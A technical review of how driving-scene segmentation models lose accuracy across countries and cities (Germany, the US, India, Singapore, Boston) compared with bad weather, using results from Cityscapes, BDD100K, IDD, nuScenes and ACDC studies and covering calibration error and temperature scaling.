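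Two other oddities are reasons for caution about the class scores. After rounding, Varma and colleagues' scores for the BDD100K model on its own dataset match those Yu and colleagues published, except that the traffic sign and traffic light scores are swapped. Varma and colleagues also write that a DRN-D-38 trained on IDD scored below 25% on bicycles, traffic lights and fences, but their transfer table gives 42%, 38% and 45% for those classes. The first test used a longer list of classes, which may account for some of the difference.

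Without the five classes, the BDD100K model averages 46% on IDD instead of 32%. The IDD model's average also rises, to 78% on the remaining 11 classes, so the gap shrinks only from 38 points to 31. The bigger change is that the American-trained model overtakes the German-trained one on Indian streets, going from 2 points behind over all 16 classes to 4 points ahead over these 11.

Even a correct table for translating one dataset's classes into another's leaves some differences in labelling rules. *Multi-Domain Incremental Learning for Semantic Segmentation* (Garg, Saluja and colleagues, 2021) treats the move from Cityscapes to BDD100K as a change of scene alone, since the class lists match, and the move to IDD as a change of both scene and classes. *Learning Semantic Segmentation from Multiple Datasets with Label Shifts* (2022) also scores only the shared classes when testing models trained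 on several driving datasets together, but this doesn't remove differences in how each dataset defines those classes. *MSeg*, which merges several segmentation datasets into one, went further by having incompatible annotations relabelled.

### How the loss differs by class

The average hides large differences between classes (IoU in %):

| Class | Cityscapes model on IDD | IDD model on IDD | IDD model on Cityscapes | Cityscapes model on Cityscapes |
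|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 72 | 92 | 81 | 98 |
| Sky | 68 | 97 | 88 | 94 |
| Building | 32 | 75 | 77 | 92 |
| Person | 30 | 73 | 74 | 81 |
| Sidewalk | 22 | 68 | 26 | 84 |
| Traffic sign | 19 | 60 | 25 | 77 |
| Bus | 19 | 78 | 17 | 78 |
| Bicycle | 10 | 42 | 55 | 76 |

Road transfers fairly well in both directions, with gaps of 20 and 17 points. Sidewalk transfers badly in both, and it is hard to tell how much of the loss comes from the streets and how much from the labelling rules. *BoMuDANet* (Kothandaraman, Chandra and Manocha, 2020) shows an Indian scene in which models trained on Cityscapes or on video game images fail to segment the dirt road correctly. But IDD also has a class for curbs and separate classes for the ground beside the road, so a model trained on it can mislabel a German sidewalk in several additional ways. Even on Indian images, the IDD model often confused drivable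 ground, non-drivable ground and vegetation.

Billboards may be one cause of the low building score. They cover whole rows of Indian shops, and a model trained on Cityscapes has no class for them, so it probably labels many of them as building or traffic sign. Even the model trained on IDD, which has a billboard class, confused billboards with both.

The other is the sky. Kothandaraman and colleagues' example also shows Cityscapes-trained and game-trained models labelling parts of an Indian sky as building, an error that lowers the score for both classes. Yu and colleagues found the same error when they ran a Cityscapes model on American images. Because the error occurs in two such different countries, the cause is more likely to be a lack of variety in Cityscapes than something unusual about Indian skies. The BDD100K model's score of 94% for sky on IDD, only 3 points below the IDD model's,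 also supports this explanation.

Buses are the clearest case of design shift. Local models scored between 57% and 78% on them, but the scores in all four transfers were between 13% and 24%. Buses are large and stand on the road in every country, so their position should help a model a lot, but they look different from one country to another. Varma and colleagues add that vehicles of every kind vary more in India, because owners keep them longer and they show more wear.

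Prior shift probably affects the scores for bicycles and motorcycles, so they don't measure only how well the model recognises these vehicles. On bicycles, which are rare in IDD, the IDD model scored 42% in India and 55% in Germany. On motorcycles, its score fell from 80% in India, where they are far more common, to 34% in Germany.

### Auto-rickshaws and shared motorcycles

Auto-rickshaw isn't one of the 16 shared classes, but auto-rickshaws may still lower a Cityscapes model's scores on other classes. Varma and colleagues don't specify whether the scoring program ignores auto-rickshaw pixels or counts them as mistakes when the model gives them another label. Suppose an image has 100 car pixels, and the model finds 90 of them but also labels 50 auto-rickshaw pixels as car. The IoU for car is 90% if the program ignores auto-rickshaws, and 90 / 150, or 60%, if it counts them as mistakes. The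 Cityscapes model's 58% for cars on IDD, against 89% for the IDD model, might include such a penalty.

Auto-rickshaws aren't a hard class for models trained on local labels. In *Evaluation of Detection and Segmentation Tasks on Driving Datasets*, Singh, Rahane and colleagues trained object detectors, which draw boxes around objects instead of labelling pixels. One of them, Faster R-CNN, reached an average precision (a detection score from 0 to 100) of 74 for Indian auto-rickshaws and 71 for Indian cars.

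Indian motorcycles often carry several people, but "rider" is also missing from the 16 classes, so the results don't directly measure how well a Cityscapes model segments three people on one seat. If the model labels some of them as pedestrians, this could lower the score for person, which at 30% is 43 points below the ceiling. Pedestrians who cross between moving vehicles instead of at crosswalks may also account for some of the loss. Varma and colleagues' pictures show that heavy shadows and dusk degrade the output of Cityscapes models too, so part of the loss may be unrelated to Indian traffic.

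### German-trained models on American streets

Yu and colleagues compared Cityscapes with BDD100K, which the Indian study did not do, using the same type of network and all 19 Cityscapes classes. The model trained on Cityscapes scored 71.4% on German images from that dataset and 37.9% on American images from BDD100K. The model trained on BDD100K scored 55.2% on the American images and 45.9% on the German ones.

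Going from Germany to the United States is worse by raw drop (33.5 points, against 9.3 in the other direction), but going from the United States to Germany is worse by gap to the ceiling (25.5 points, against 17.3). The American-trained model's raw drop is small mainly because its home score was low, so it is not good evidence that the model is more robust.

BDD100K is still difficult for models trained on it. *Backbone Matters* (2026) trained and tested 52 networks on the dataset, and the best reached 62.6%. The low resolution of 1,280 by 720 pixels and the windshield reflections probably contribute to the difficulty.

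Night scenes are rare among the pixel-labelled images, but they also seem to be harder in themselves, and this seems to matter more than their unfamiliarity. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues trained object detectors on 30,000 BDD100K images each. A detector trained on daytime images had an average precision of 30.6 by day and 23.6 at other times, a drop of 7 points. A detector trained on images from those other times scored 25.3 on them, less than 2 points higher than the daytime detector.

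Some class scores are better measures of the effect of location than others. The Cityscapes model's score for bicycles fell from 74.8% to 22.3%, but the BDD100K model scored only 21.7% on the same images, so training in the United States brought no advantage for that class.

On traffic signs, by contrast, the German-trained model fell from 75.4% to 36.2%, while the American-trained model scored 57.8%. If the sign and light columns are swapped in Yu and colleagues' table but correct in Varma and colleagues' copy, the American-trained model's score is 51.7%. The gap between the two models is therefore about 16 to 22 points. In the example images, the Cityscapes model mislabels a highway sign that the BDD100K model labels correctly. Yu and colleagues suspect that differences in infrastructure between the two countries are the cause.

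Some of the accuracy lost on American roads may come from the hood of the car that filmed Cityscapes, which is visible at the bottom of the German images. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to the hood and so made mistakes in the lower part of images from other cars. That part of a street image is mostly road, and the Cityscapes model's road score fell from 97.7% to 79.9% on BDD100K. With a smaller 22-layer version of the network, it fell to 60.0%. Differences in the road surface alone are unlikely to explain such large drops.

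Yu and colleagues also report that, surprisingly, the BDD100K model matched or beat the Cityscapes model on some classes in German images, such as bicycle. This result probably comes from a mistake in their table. The table lists the BDD100K model's scores on German images as 85.5% for bicycle, 28.4% for car, 86.8% for terrain and 29.1% for vegetation. The columns appear to be shuffled, with 85.5% belonging to cars and 86.8% to vegetation. The order of the columns doesn't affect the 45.9% average.

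### Does Indian training data transfer better?

Varma and colleagues point out that their IDD model did better on the two foreign datasets than models trained on those datasets did on IDD. One possible reason is that Indian scenes are more varied, so a model trained on them learns more general features. The amount of training data could also matter, since IDD has more than twice as many training images as the 2,975 in Cityscapes. Or IDD may be a harder test for models trained elsewhere.

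Combining the two studies helps to choose between these. Averaging Yu and colleagues' class scores over the 16 shared classes fills in the two missing transfers (mIoU in %):

| | Tested on Cityscapes | Tested on BDD100K | Tested on IDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Cityscapes | 76 | 43 | 34 |
| Trained on BDD100K | 50 to 52 | 60 | 32 |
| Trained on IDD | 49 | 44 | 70 |

(The range in the second row allows for the shuffled columns.)

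Models trained in another country score around 50% on Cityscapes, 43% or 44% on BDD100K and 32% to 34% on IDD. Their averages vary widely with the test dataset but hardly at all with where they were trained. This would hold even if the BDD100K model's five zeros on IDD were a mistake, because replacing them with the Cityscapes model's scores on those classes would raise its average only to 37%.

So most of the asymmetry seems to arise when IDD is the test set. But a model trained on IDD scores 70% on it, 10 points more than a model trained on BDD100K scores on BDD100K, so IDD isn't hard in general. Models trained in other countries must lose accuracy on IDD because of something specific to it, whether that is the streets, the camera or the labelling rules.

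BDD100K is the fairest test of the other explanations because it is foreign to both the German-trained and the Indian-trained model. Their averages are nearly the same, but the Indian-trained model scored higher on 12 of the 16 classes. It reached 57% on people against 49%, 34% on motorcycles against 22%, and 44% on bicycles against 22%. Its bicycle score was also twice the local model's. Much lower scores on sidewalks (16% against 42%), traffic lights (13% against 36%) and traffic signs (18% against 36%) offset this lead.

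Indian training images seem to help with most things on an American street but to be poor for learning street furniture. Lights and signs in India are difficult even for models trained there. Singh and colleagues' Faster R-CNN had an average precision of 29 for traffic lights on IDD and 64 on BDD100K, and they attribute the low Indian scores partly to a shortage of labelled examples.

It isn't clear whether the advantage on the other 12 classes comes from the variety of the training images or from their number. Neither study trained a model on a random 2,975 images from IDD, which would have shown how much the extra images helped. BDD100K provides some evidence that a large number of images isn't necessary. The version that Yu and colleagues used had only 3,683 training images, yet the model trained on it did at least as well in Germany as the IDD model. *Prototypical Progressive Alignment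 and Reweighting for Generalizable Semantic Segmentation* (2025) lists 7,000 training images for the current version. BDD100K's images are varied, however. *Continual Learning for Class- and Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (2022) contrasts their mix of highways, night drives and bad weather with the much narrower range of Cityscapes.

According to *Seamless Scene Segmentation*, the IDD camera was also mounted higher, on the roof of the car rather than behind the windshield as in Cityscapes and BDD100K. A higher viewpoint changes how much road is visible and how much one vehicle hides the next. This could explain some of the difficulty both foreign models had with IDD, but neither study separates the effect of camera height from the effect of the country.

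## New cities filmed with the same cameras

When the same cameras filmed two cities, camera height can't explain a loss of accuracy between them. Cityscapes and nuScenes both allow this comparison. Cityscapes covers similar cities in and around Germany, while nuScenes covers Boston and Singapore, which are very different.

Using the same camera in every city removes one source of error. Leipnitz, Strutz and Jokisch, in *Performance Assessment of Convolutional Neural Networks for Semantic Image Segmentation*, took eight networks trained on Cityscapes and changed the brightness, contrast and saturation of the validation images, as a different camera might. Changes in saturation (how vivid the colours are) lowered the scores most. Darkening also lowered them sharply, because Cityscapes images are already dark and many objects turned black. The streets were the same, so location did not cause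 these drops. If two datasets were filmed with different cameras, a similar drop between them could easily be mistaken for an effect of location.

### Cityscapes tests on unfamiliar cities

Cordts and colleagues took their 5,000 finely labelled images from 27 cities. *FedDrive* (2022), a benchmark in which many vehicles train a shared model, counts 18 cities in the training set (2,975 images). Three more are in the validation set (500 images), which leaves six for the test set (1,525 images).

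The cities were deliberately divided so that each set has equal shares of large, medium and small cities, of different parts of Germany, and of images from the beginning, middle and end of the year. Because no city appears in two sets, a network can't raise its score by remembering a particular building or junction, and home scores such as the 76% in the Indian comparison already come from new cities.

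The validation and test cities seem about equally hard. The eight networks that Leipnitz and colleagues compared average 70.9% on the validation set and 71.8% on the test set. One of them, TuSimple-DUC, scored 83.7% on the validation set and 77.6% on the test set. The downloaded version may have been trained on the validation images, which would have made it familiar with cities that the split is meant to keep unseen.

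### The loss between similar cities

Measuring the accuracy loss directly would require training a network on some streets in one city, such as Stuttgart, and testing it both on other streets there and in a new city. None of the experiments described here does this, so the loss has to be estimated indirectly.

Cordts and colleagues trained FCN-8s on two sets of images and scored both versions on the test cities. The version trained on only the 500 validation images, from Frankfurt, Lindau and Münster, scored 58.3%. The version trained on the training and validation images together, 3,475 images from 21 cities, scored 65.3%. The first version was trained on a seventh as many cities but also about a seventh as many images, and fewer images would lower the score even if every city looked alike. Training on fewer cities therefore presumably accounts for less than the full 7-point difference.

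The earlier finding that scores varied by less than 1.5 points between regions and city sizes also came from these 500 images. Three cities were apparently enough for a network to do about equally well across the dataset. Which cities it trains on still matters a little. *Improving Semantic Segmentation via Video Propagation and Label Relaxation* (2018) left out three different groups of three cities in turn, and the models trained without Mönchengladbach, Strasbourg and Stuttgart did best on the test set.

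Hoffman and colleagues treated the move from the training cities to the validation cities as a domain adaptation problem. They classed it as a small shift, compared with a change of season or a move from video games to real streets. Their model scored 64.0% in the validation cities before adaptation and 67.8% after. They give no score for other images of the training cities, so we can't tell how much accuracy the model lost in the new ones. The gain from adaptation is at best a rough guide to that loss.

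The first step, which aligns the features of all classes together, produced 3.6 of those 3.8 points. The second step, which adjusts each class separately, noticeably helped only traffic lights, riders and trains. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that a new city changes the overall look of the images more than the look of individual classes. Cars and people gained about one point each from the two steps combined, while terrain, such as grass and soil, gained 13.

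Other researchers have trained networks on Cityscapes city by city. *Representation Compensation Networks for Continual Semantic Segmentation* (2022) treats each city as a separate domain, and *A Survey on Continual Semantic Segmentation* (2023) collects results for several orders of training. A network that learned 11 cities together and then two groups of five ended at 61.7%. One that learned the last ten cities one at a time ended at 60.4%, only 1.3 points lower, even though its final round of training used a single city. This suggests that German cities don't differ greatly, because otherwise the network should have adjusted to the last city and become worse at the rest.

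Three methods meant to stop a network forgetting what it learned earlier (LwF, LwF-MC and ILT) scored 2 to 3.4 points below plain training in these two cases. *Representation Compensation Networks for Continual Semantic Segmentation* reports that its own method does help by retaining earlier learning, so the network probably forgets something when it moves to new cities. Plain training scored much lower, 42.9%, when all 21 cities were added one at a time. That network also finished on a single city, so its low score is more likely due to a poor start, with so few images in the first round.

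Similar cities may be easy even with a different camera. Cordts and colleagues applied a Cityscapes network, without further training, to CamVid images from Cambridge and to two labelled sets of images from Karlsruhe. They measured average recall, the share of each class's true pixels that the network finds, averaged over classes. The Cityscapes network scored 72.6% in Cambridge, where the best published network had reached 62.9%. In Karlsruhe, the corresponding scores were 70.9% and 61.6% on one set, and 81.2% and 82.2% on the other. The competing networks were trained on much smaller datasets, so their scores are a weak guide to the best recall possible on these images. Still, the Cityscapes network probably could not have matched them if it lost a lot of accuracy in every new city.

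These results suggest that models lose a few points of accuracy, perhaps less, between similar cities. They provide little evidence about the loss between cities as different as Boston and Singapore.

### Labelling a map instead of an image

Tests on nuScenes often use map-view segmentation, in which the model labels a map of the ground around the car instead of the pixels of an image. *Cross-view Transformers for real-time Map-view Semantic Segmentation* (Zhou and Krähenbühl, 2022) describes a model of this kind that is often used in comparisons. It takes images from the car's six cameras and outputs a grid of 200 by 200 cells, covering 100 by 100 metres with the car in the middle. For each half-metre cell, it estimates the probability that it is drivable or that a vehicle occupies it.

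The difficulty is that a pixel doesn't reveal how far away its contents are. Each pixel corresponds to a ray leaving the camera in some direction d. If the camera is at position t, the ray points at a place x when d has the same direction as x − t. The cosine of the angle between them measures this:

sim = d · (x − t) / (‖d‖ ‖x − t‖)

The value is 1 when the ray points exactly at x, and lower otherwise. The model can't use this formula directly because the height of the ground at x is unknown. Instead, it replaces the directions with lists of numbers that it learns in training, adds information about what the image shows, and uses the resulting similarity as a weight. Each map cell then draws mostly on the parts of the six images that are likely to show it.

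Scores on this task are sensitive to errors in distance. If the model recognises a car 4.5 metres long but places it one metre too far ahead, the predicted and true outlines overlap for 3.5 metres and together cover 5.5, so the IoU is 64%. An error of two metres lowers it to 38%. A model that labels image pixels could still label every pixel of the same car correctly.

The model also has to fill in road hidden behind a lorry or around a corner. It can only do this from what roads usually look like in its training cities, so an unfamiliar street layout may reduce its accuracy more than it would an ordinary segmentation model's.

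### From Singapore to Boston

*CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used this model in CityTransfer-Bench, which tests how well driving software trained in three districts of Singapore works in Boston. The model scored 43.5% in Boston when trained only on Singapore and 76.0% when trained on both cities.

They describe these figures as averages over all classes but don't list the classes. The figures probably cover only drivable area. On the usual nuScenes test, Zhou and Krähenbühl reported 74.3% for drivable area and 36.0% for vehicles, which average about 55%.

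*HierDAMap* (2025) supports this reading. It tests another map-view model in both directions, first without adaptation and then after training on unlabelled images of the target city (IoU in %):

| | Drivable area | Walkway | Lane divider | Pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston → Singapore, source-only | 40.2 | 7.0 | 9.7 | 6.3 |
| Boston → Singapore, adapted | 51.6 | 15.6 | 14.3 | 9.8 |
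| Singapore → Boston, source-only | 44.7 | 11.5 | 8.4 | 2.6 |
| Singapore → Boston, adapted | 50.2 | 19.0 | 13.9 | 4.9 |

The source-only score for drivable area in Boston is 44.7%, close to the 43.5% in CityTransfer-Bench. These models therefore seem to score in the forties on drivable area in the other city, whichever city they were trained on. They barely detect walkways, dividers and crossings. Dividers are so thin that an error of half a metre can be enough to miss one.

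### Familiar streets in the ceiling

The 76.0% is harder to interpret because the model may have trained on most of the test frames. Qian and colleagues write that it trained on the full nuScenes dataset and that the benchmark tests on all Boston scenes. If both statements are true, about 84% of the test frames were also training frames, since *ConDA* (2021) counts 15,695 Boston frames for training and 3,090 for evaluation.

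The scores make this less likely. A model tested mostly on its own training images should do much better than usual, but 76.0% is only 1.7 points above the published result for drivable area. In the same benchmark, an object detector trained on both cities reached an average precision of only 16.5 out of 100, which would be surprisingly low for images it had seen. Qian and colleagues also call the Boston test set "held-out", so they may have used only the 3,090 evaluation frames.

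A model trained and tested on the official nuScenes split would be tested mostly on streets it saw in training. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) measured the distance from each validation frame to the nearest training frame and found that 79.4% were within five metres of one. This happens because the nuScenes cars drove the same roads repeatedly and the official split divides the data by drive rather than by location.

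Testing on streets that are also in the training data raises scores much more for map-view segmentation than for finding cars, because the road stays the same from day to day while the cars change. A model can recognise a building or a sign and recall the shape of the road beside it from training. When *Localization Is All You Evaluate* retested map-view methods on streets away from the training data, some lost more than 45 points of average precision.

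*UniFusion* (2022) found a similar drop when it split the data by city area. Its model scored 82.0% for road on the usual split and 42.6% on the new one. In a separate test on lane dividers, crossings and road boundaries, a stronger image network raised the average score from 53.6% to 57.4% on the usual split but lowered it from 26.5% to 25.6% on the new one. Part of the gain on the usual split apparently came from memorizing the streets in nuScenes.

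So the gap of 32.5 points compares a model that has probably never seen Boston with one that has seen most of the test streets. A fair upper bound would come from a model trained on some Boston streets and tested on others. It would almost certainly be below 76.0%, but none of these papers reports it. *DualCross* (2023) divides Boston's 467 scenes into 350 for training and 117 for testing, which is only a partial solution because a training scene and a test scene may still show the same street. The split that *Localization Is All You Evaluate* proposes for new streets in known cities would be more suitable, since only 0.9% of its validation frames lie within five metres of a training frame.

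The model trained on both cities also had more data, 28,130 frames against 12,435. This seems to matter less. When Qian and colleagues cut the labelled Singapore data in half, the best version of their model lost about 2 points, and with a fifth of the data it lost 3. (That version had also trained on synthetic images, which may have softened the loss.)

### Driving on the other side

Cars drive on the left in Singapore and on the right in Boston, so on a map centred on the car, oncoming lanes are usually on the right in Singapore and on the left in Boston. A model trained only in Singapore may learn to predict more road on the right, and it would then predict the wrong layout wherever a Boston street is partly hidden.

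None of these papers measures how much accuracy models lose because Singapore drives on the left and Boston on the right. A simple test would be to mirror the Singapore scenes, including the camera positions and maps, and train a second model on them. If that model did much better in Boston than the original, a good part of the loss would come from the side of the road, and it would be easy to fix. Mirroring wouldn't remove the other differences between the cities, including street width, markings and buildings. The weather and light may differ too, since the benchmark doesn't match them between the two cities.

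### Synthetic images of Boston

Qian and colleagues propose CityGen, a method meant to reduce the loss of accuracy without any labels from Boston. It generates images that keep the layout of a labelled driving scene but look like Boston.

A program first projects the lane lines from the Singapore map, and the boxes around vehicles and people, into each camera's view to outline where everything should be. A model that handles both images and text describes unlabelled video from Boston, including its buildings, vegetation and light. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps, then generates new images using the outline for the layout and a Boston description for the appearance. Because the road and the vehicles stay where they were, the Singapore labels still fit the new images.

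The map-view model trained on these images for 17,500 steps and then on real Singapore images for another 17,500. Its score in Boston rose from 43.5% to 50.8%, which closes 23% of the gap to the model that scored 76.0%. A fairer upper bound would be lower than 76.0%, so the share of the gap closed would be larger.

Only part of the gain comes from Boston's appearance. With descriptions of Singapore in place of Boston, the score was 46.1%, 2.7 points above the baseline. Artificial images seem to help somewhat whichever city they resemble, and the Boston descriptions added the other 4.7 points. The quality of the generator also matters. Images from two older methods, MagicDriveV2 and Panacea, lowered the score to 38.3% and 39.8%.

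The result is very close to the 50.2% that *HierDAMap* reached in Boston with more conventional domain adaptation. Both methods need unlabelled images of the city. CityGen changes the appearance of the streets but keeps Singapore's road layout and left-hand traffic. If much of the remaining loss comes from the layout, improving the images' appearance won't recover it.

### Laser points in Singapore

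Another group of experiments, usually called "USA/Singapore", trains models on data from Boston and tests them on data from Singapore. The models label individual points in the car's laser scans. The scanner measures distance directly, so the models don't have to estimate where things are.

*UniD-Shift* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) combined the scans with camera images and reached 74.5% mIoU in Singapore. Its results table lists 69.4% for an earlier method, *xMUDA* (2019), but gives the same three scores to another method, logCORAL, so one row may be a copying mistake. The table also lists 70.4% for an older and simpler approach, in which the model trains on its own predictions for Singapore.

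These scores look much better than the map-view results, but the task is easier. *Visual Foundation Models Boost Cross-Modal Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for 3D Semantic Segmentation* (2024) uses six broad classes: vehicle, driveable surface, sidewalk, terrain, manmade and vegetation. Mistaking a bus for a truck doesn't lower the score because both are vehicles, and pedestrians and traffic cones aren't scored.

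Zhang and colleagues' results allow only a rough estimate of the loss, because they include neither an unadapted model nor one trained on labelled Singapore data. On the ordinary nuScenes validation set, with training data from both cities, their model scored 97.1% on driveable surface, 91.3% on manmade objects, 88.9% on vegetation, 77.8% on sidewalk and 77.7% on terrain. If its 93.8% on cars is used for all vehicles, the average is about 88%, which is 13 points above the 74.5% in Singapore. The real gap to a Singapore-trained model could be smaller, because the ordinary validation set covers both cities and many familiar streets. But the methods in this comparison adapt to unlabelled Singapore data, and the loss would probably be larger without that.

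Labelling a little of the Singapore data recovers little of the lost accuracy. *UniDA3D* (2022) reached 71.3% with no Singapore labels and 72.8% after labelling 5% of the data. When it selected the Boston scenes most useful for adapting to Singapore, it tended to choose narrow roads, which suggests that street width is one difference that matters. The side of the road that traffic drives on may matter less here than in the map-view tests, because Zhang and colleagues randomly flip their training data, and flipping a laser scan from left to right turns a Boston street into one where traffic keeps left.

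## A new country compared with bad weather

Every car eventually drives in rain and darkness, so the accuracy a model loses in bad weather is a useful comparison for what it loses in a new country. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023), de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues measured both losses on the same models. They trained a range of networks on Cityscapes, then tested them on IDD for the change of country and on ACDC for fog, night, rain and snow. They also checked whether the models' confidence still matched their accuracy. This matters because a car could slow down wherever its model's confidence is low, but that only helps if confidence is low where the model is wrong.

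### Scores in India and in bad weather

None of the networks were trained on IDD or ACDC images. De Jorge and colleagues scored them on the 19 Cityscapes classes and ignored pixels of all other classes, so how a model labels an auto-rickshaw doesn't affect its score. Each network was trained with its original recipe, which lets it perform at its best, but the recipes differ between networks.

ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B are convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the image. SegFormer-B5 and Segmenter are transformers, which split the image into patches and combine information from patches that may be far apart.

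| mIoU (%) | Cityscapes | IDD | ACDC | Drop to IDD | Drop to ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.4 | 57.5 | 47.5 | 18.9 | 28.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 81.6 | 65.7 | 60.6 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| SegFormer-B5 | 80.9 | 62.5 | 59.4 | 18.5 | 21.5 |
| Segmenter | 76.2 | 62.0 | 63.2 | 14.2 | 13.0 |

ResNet-50 lost 10 points more in bad weather than in India, ConvNeXt-B 5 points more and SegFormer-B5 3 points more. Segmenter lost 1.3 points more in India than in bad weather. This difference is small, but a second Segmenter, trained for half as many steps, also scored lower in India (60.7% on IDD) than in bad weather (63.0% on ACDC).

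A model's Cityscapes score is a poor guide to how much accuracy it will lose in a new country or in bad weather. ResNet-50 and Segmenter score almost the same on Cityscapes, but Segmenter is 4.5 points ahead in India and almost 16 points ahead in bad weather. De Jorge and colleagues found the same pattern across all their models. Newer networks gained the most where the test images differed most from Cityscapes.

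"Bad weather" here includes night, which makes up a quarter of ACDC. Sakaridis and colleagues tested five Cityscapes-trained networks on each condition, and all five did worst at night. One, DeepLabv3+, scored 50.0% in rain, 45.7% in fog, 42.0% in snow and 25.0% at night. Its average over the three daytime conditions is about 4 points higher than its score on all the images. If the same were true of ConvNeXt-B and SegFormer-B5, they would lose about as much accuracy in daytime fog, rain and snow as they do in India.

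Each drop also includes the effect of a change of camera, since both test sets used different cameras from Cityscapes. Different labelling rules lower only the Indian scores, because IDD has its own class definitions, while ACDC's annotators followed those of Cityscapes. The Indian streets themselves therefore probably account for only part of the drops in the table.

### Why 57% here and 34% in 2018

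The 57.5% for ResNet-50 in India is hard to reconcile with the 34% that Varma and colleagues reported for a Cityscapes-trained network on the same dataset. The papers document only some of the differences between the two tests:

| | Varma and colleagues | de Jorge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | DRN-D-38 | ResNet-50, in a version called BiT |
| Training on Cityscapes | Not stated | Public MMSegmentation toolkit, 80,000 steps for most networks |
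| Classes in the average | 16 | 19 |
| Pixels of other classes | Not stated | Ignored |
| Image size given to the network | Not stated | Not stated |
| Table matching IDD labels to Cityscapes labels | Not stated | Not stated |

The class list can't explain the difference. The longer list adds rider, terrain and train, which are not easy classes. Even if ResNet-50 had scored 100% on all three, its average over the other 16 would still be 49.5%, 15 points above the older result.

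The network and its training probably explain a good part of the 23-point gap between 34% and 57%. On all 19 classes, DRN-D-38 scored 71.4% on Cityscapes in Yu and colleagues' experiment, 5 points below ResNet-50. The difference between two networks can be much larger on datasets they were not trained on. HRNet, which Sakaridis and colleagues also tested, reaches 80.4% on Cityscapes but only 35.3% on ACDC, 12 points below de Jorge and colleagues' ResNet-50, even though ResNet-50 is weaker on Cityscapes. Label matching can't be the reason, since ACDC and Cityscapes have the same classes. Sakaridis and colleagues suspected that HRNet had overfitted to Cityscapes, and when they trained it on both datasets, it scored 74.8% on ACDC and lost no accuracy on Cityscapes. A newer network also gained 8 to 13 points on the same images from Rome, Rio, Tokyo and Taipei. Effects of this size would cover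 about half of the gap.

Image size is a less likely explanation. Varma and colleagues shrank IDD's labels to an eighth of their width and height, in the same kind of test that Neuhold and colleagues had run on Mapillary Vistas. The labels still scored 90% mIoU on 26 classes, so losing fine detail lowers the score relatively little. A network might lose more accuracy than this if objects appeared much smaller than in its training images, but neither paper gives the sizes needed to check.

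The remaining difference seems most likely to come from the scoring. The 2018 program may have counted pixels of unfamiliar classes, such as auto-rickshaws and billboards, as mistakes, while de Jorge and colleagues excluded them. Confirming this would require the original evaluation code.

The newer figure is the better estimate of what a well-trained Cityscapes model achieves in India, because its class list is documented and all eight of the training runs that de Jorge and colleagues tabulate scored between 57% and 66% on IDD. With this figure, ResNet-50 falls about 13 points short of the 70% that Varma and colleagues' network reached after training on IDD, instead of 36. A ResNet-50 trained on IDD would probably beat that older network, so the true gap between Cityscapes training and local training may be several points wider. For ACDC, where DeepLabv3+ reached 70.0% after local training,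 the same rough calculation gives a gap of 22 points, so by this measure too, ResNet-50 loses more in bad weather than in India.

### Calibration error

A model's confidence in a pixel is the probability it gives to the class it chose. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. To measure how far a model is from this, researchers sort pixels into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of pixels that are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference, weighted by the number of pixels n_i in each bin:

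ECE = Σ (n_i / n) · |accuracy_i − confidence_i|

Suppose 600 of 1,000 pixels have a confidence of 95%, and 570 of them (95%) are correct. The other 400 have a confidence of 80%, but only 240 (60%) are correct. Confidence matches accuracy in the first bin and exceeds it by 20 points in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 20, or 8 points.

de Jorge and colleagues calculated the ECE from 20,000 random pixels per image:

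| ECE (percentage points) | Cityscapes | IDD | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.7 | 5.2 | 19.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8 | 5.3 | 20.1 |
| SegFormer-B5 | 1.9 | 6.5 | 21.4 |
| Segmenter | 0.8 | 4.1 | 18.6 |

ConvNeXt-B's calibration error is more than six times as large in India as in Germany, and about 25 times as large in bad weather. Newer networks are hardly better calibrated than ResNet-50, although they are clearly more accurate.

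The effects of location and weather differ far more in calibration than in mIoU. Segmenter has about the same mIoU on IDD and ACDC, but its calibration error (ECE) is over four times as large on ACDC. One likely reason is that ECE gives each pixel equal weight, while mIoU gives each class equal weight. Bad weather causes errors on large surfaces. The Cityscapes-trained DeepLabv2 that Sakaridis and colleagues tested on ACDC had an IoU of only 44.2% for sky and 51.1% for building. In India, more of the errors may be in small or rare classes such as traffic signs and bicycles, which lower the mIoU but contain few pixels.

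An ECE of 5 points could hide much greater overconfidence about people and signs, because the average includes large areas of road and sky that are easy to classify. The Indian figures also look better because they exclude unfamiliar classes such as auto-rickshaws, which a Cityscapes model always gets wrong, however confident it is.

### Noticing failure in a new country

Even the average error matters if a car relies on a fixed confidence threshold. For example, the threshold might be set so that 1% of the pixels above it are wrong in Germany. If accuracy above the threshold falls by 5 points in India while confidence stays the same, 6% will be wrong, and the car will have no sign of the change.

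The standard remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's scores by one number, the temperature, before they become probabilities. This changes the model's confidence but never the class it chooses. With two classes and scores of 4 and 2, the model's confidence in the first class is 88%. At a temperature of 2, the scores become 2 and 1, and the confidence falls to 73%. De Jorge and colleagues picked the temperature on Cityscapes images. This improved calibration overall, but a temperature that corrects slight overconfidence in Germany is too low for India, and the error on IDD and ACDC stayed much larger than on Cityscapes.

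Local temperature scaling, in which a small extra network picks a separate temperature for every pixel, worked better. Although this network was trained only on Cityscapes, it reduced calibration error on both other datasets, most of all on ACDC. Confidence also separated correct pixels from wrong ones better on ACDC, but not significantly better on IDD. Adding labelled images from all three datasets improved calibration abroad further, but a model entering a new country may not have local labels.

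A car could also check whether a whole image is unfamiliar. De Jorge and colleagues tested this by averaging the confidence over each image and measuring how well the average separated Cityscapes images from IDD and ACDC images. More accurate networks did worse, and the best detector was a small ResNet-18. The test pooled IDD and ACDC, so it doesn't show how well a network can distinguish Indian roads from snowy ones.

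A pixel from an unfamiliar Indian class, such as auto-rickshaw or billboard, got a lower confidence score than a pixel from a familiar class roughly 70% to 80% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Low confidence therefore gives some warning of an auto-rickshaw, but a car that relied on it would miss many auto-rickshaws or often stop for ordinary road.

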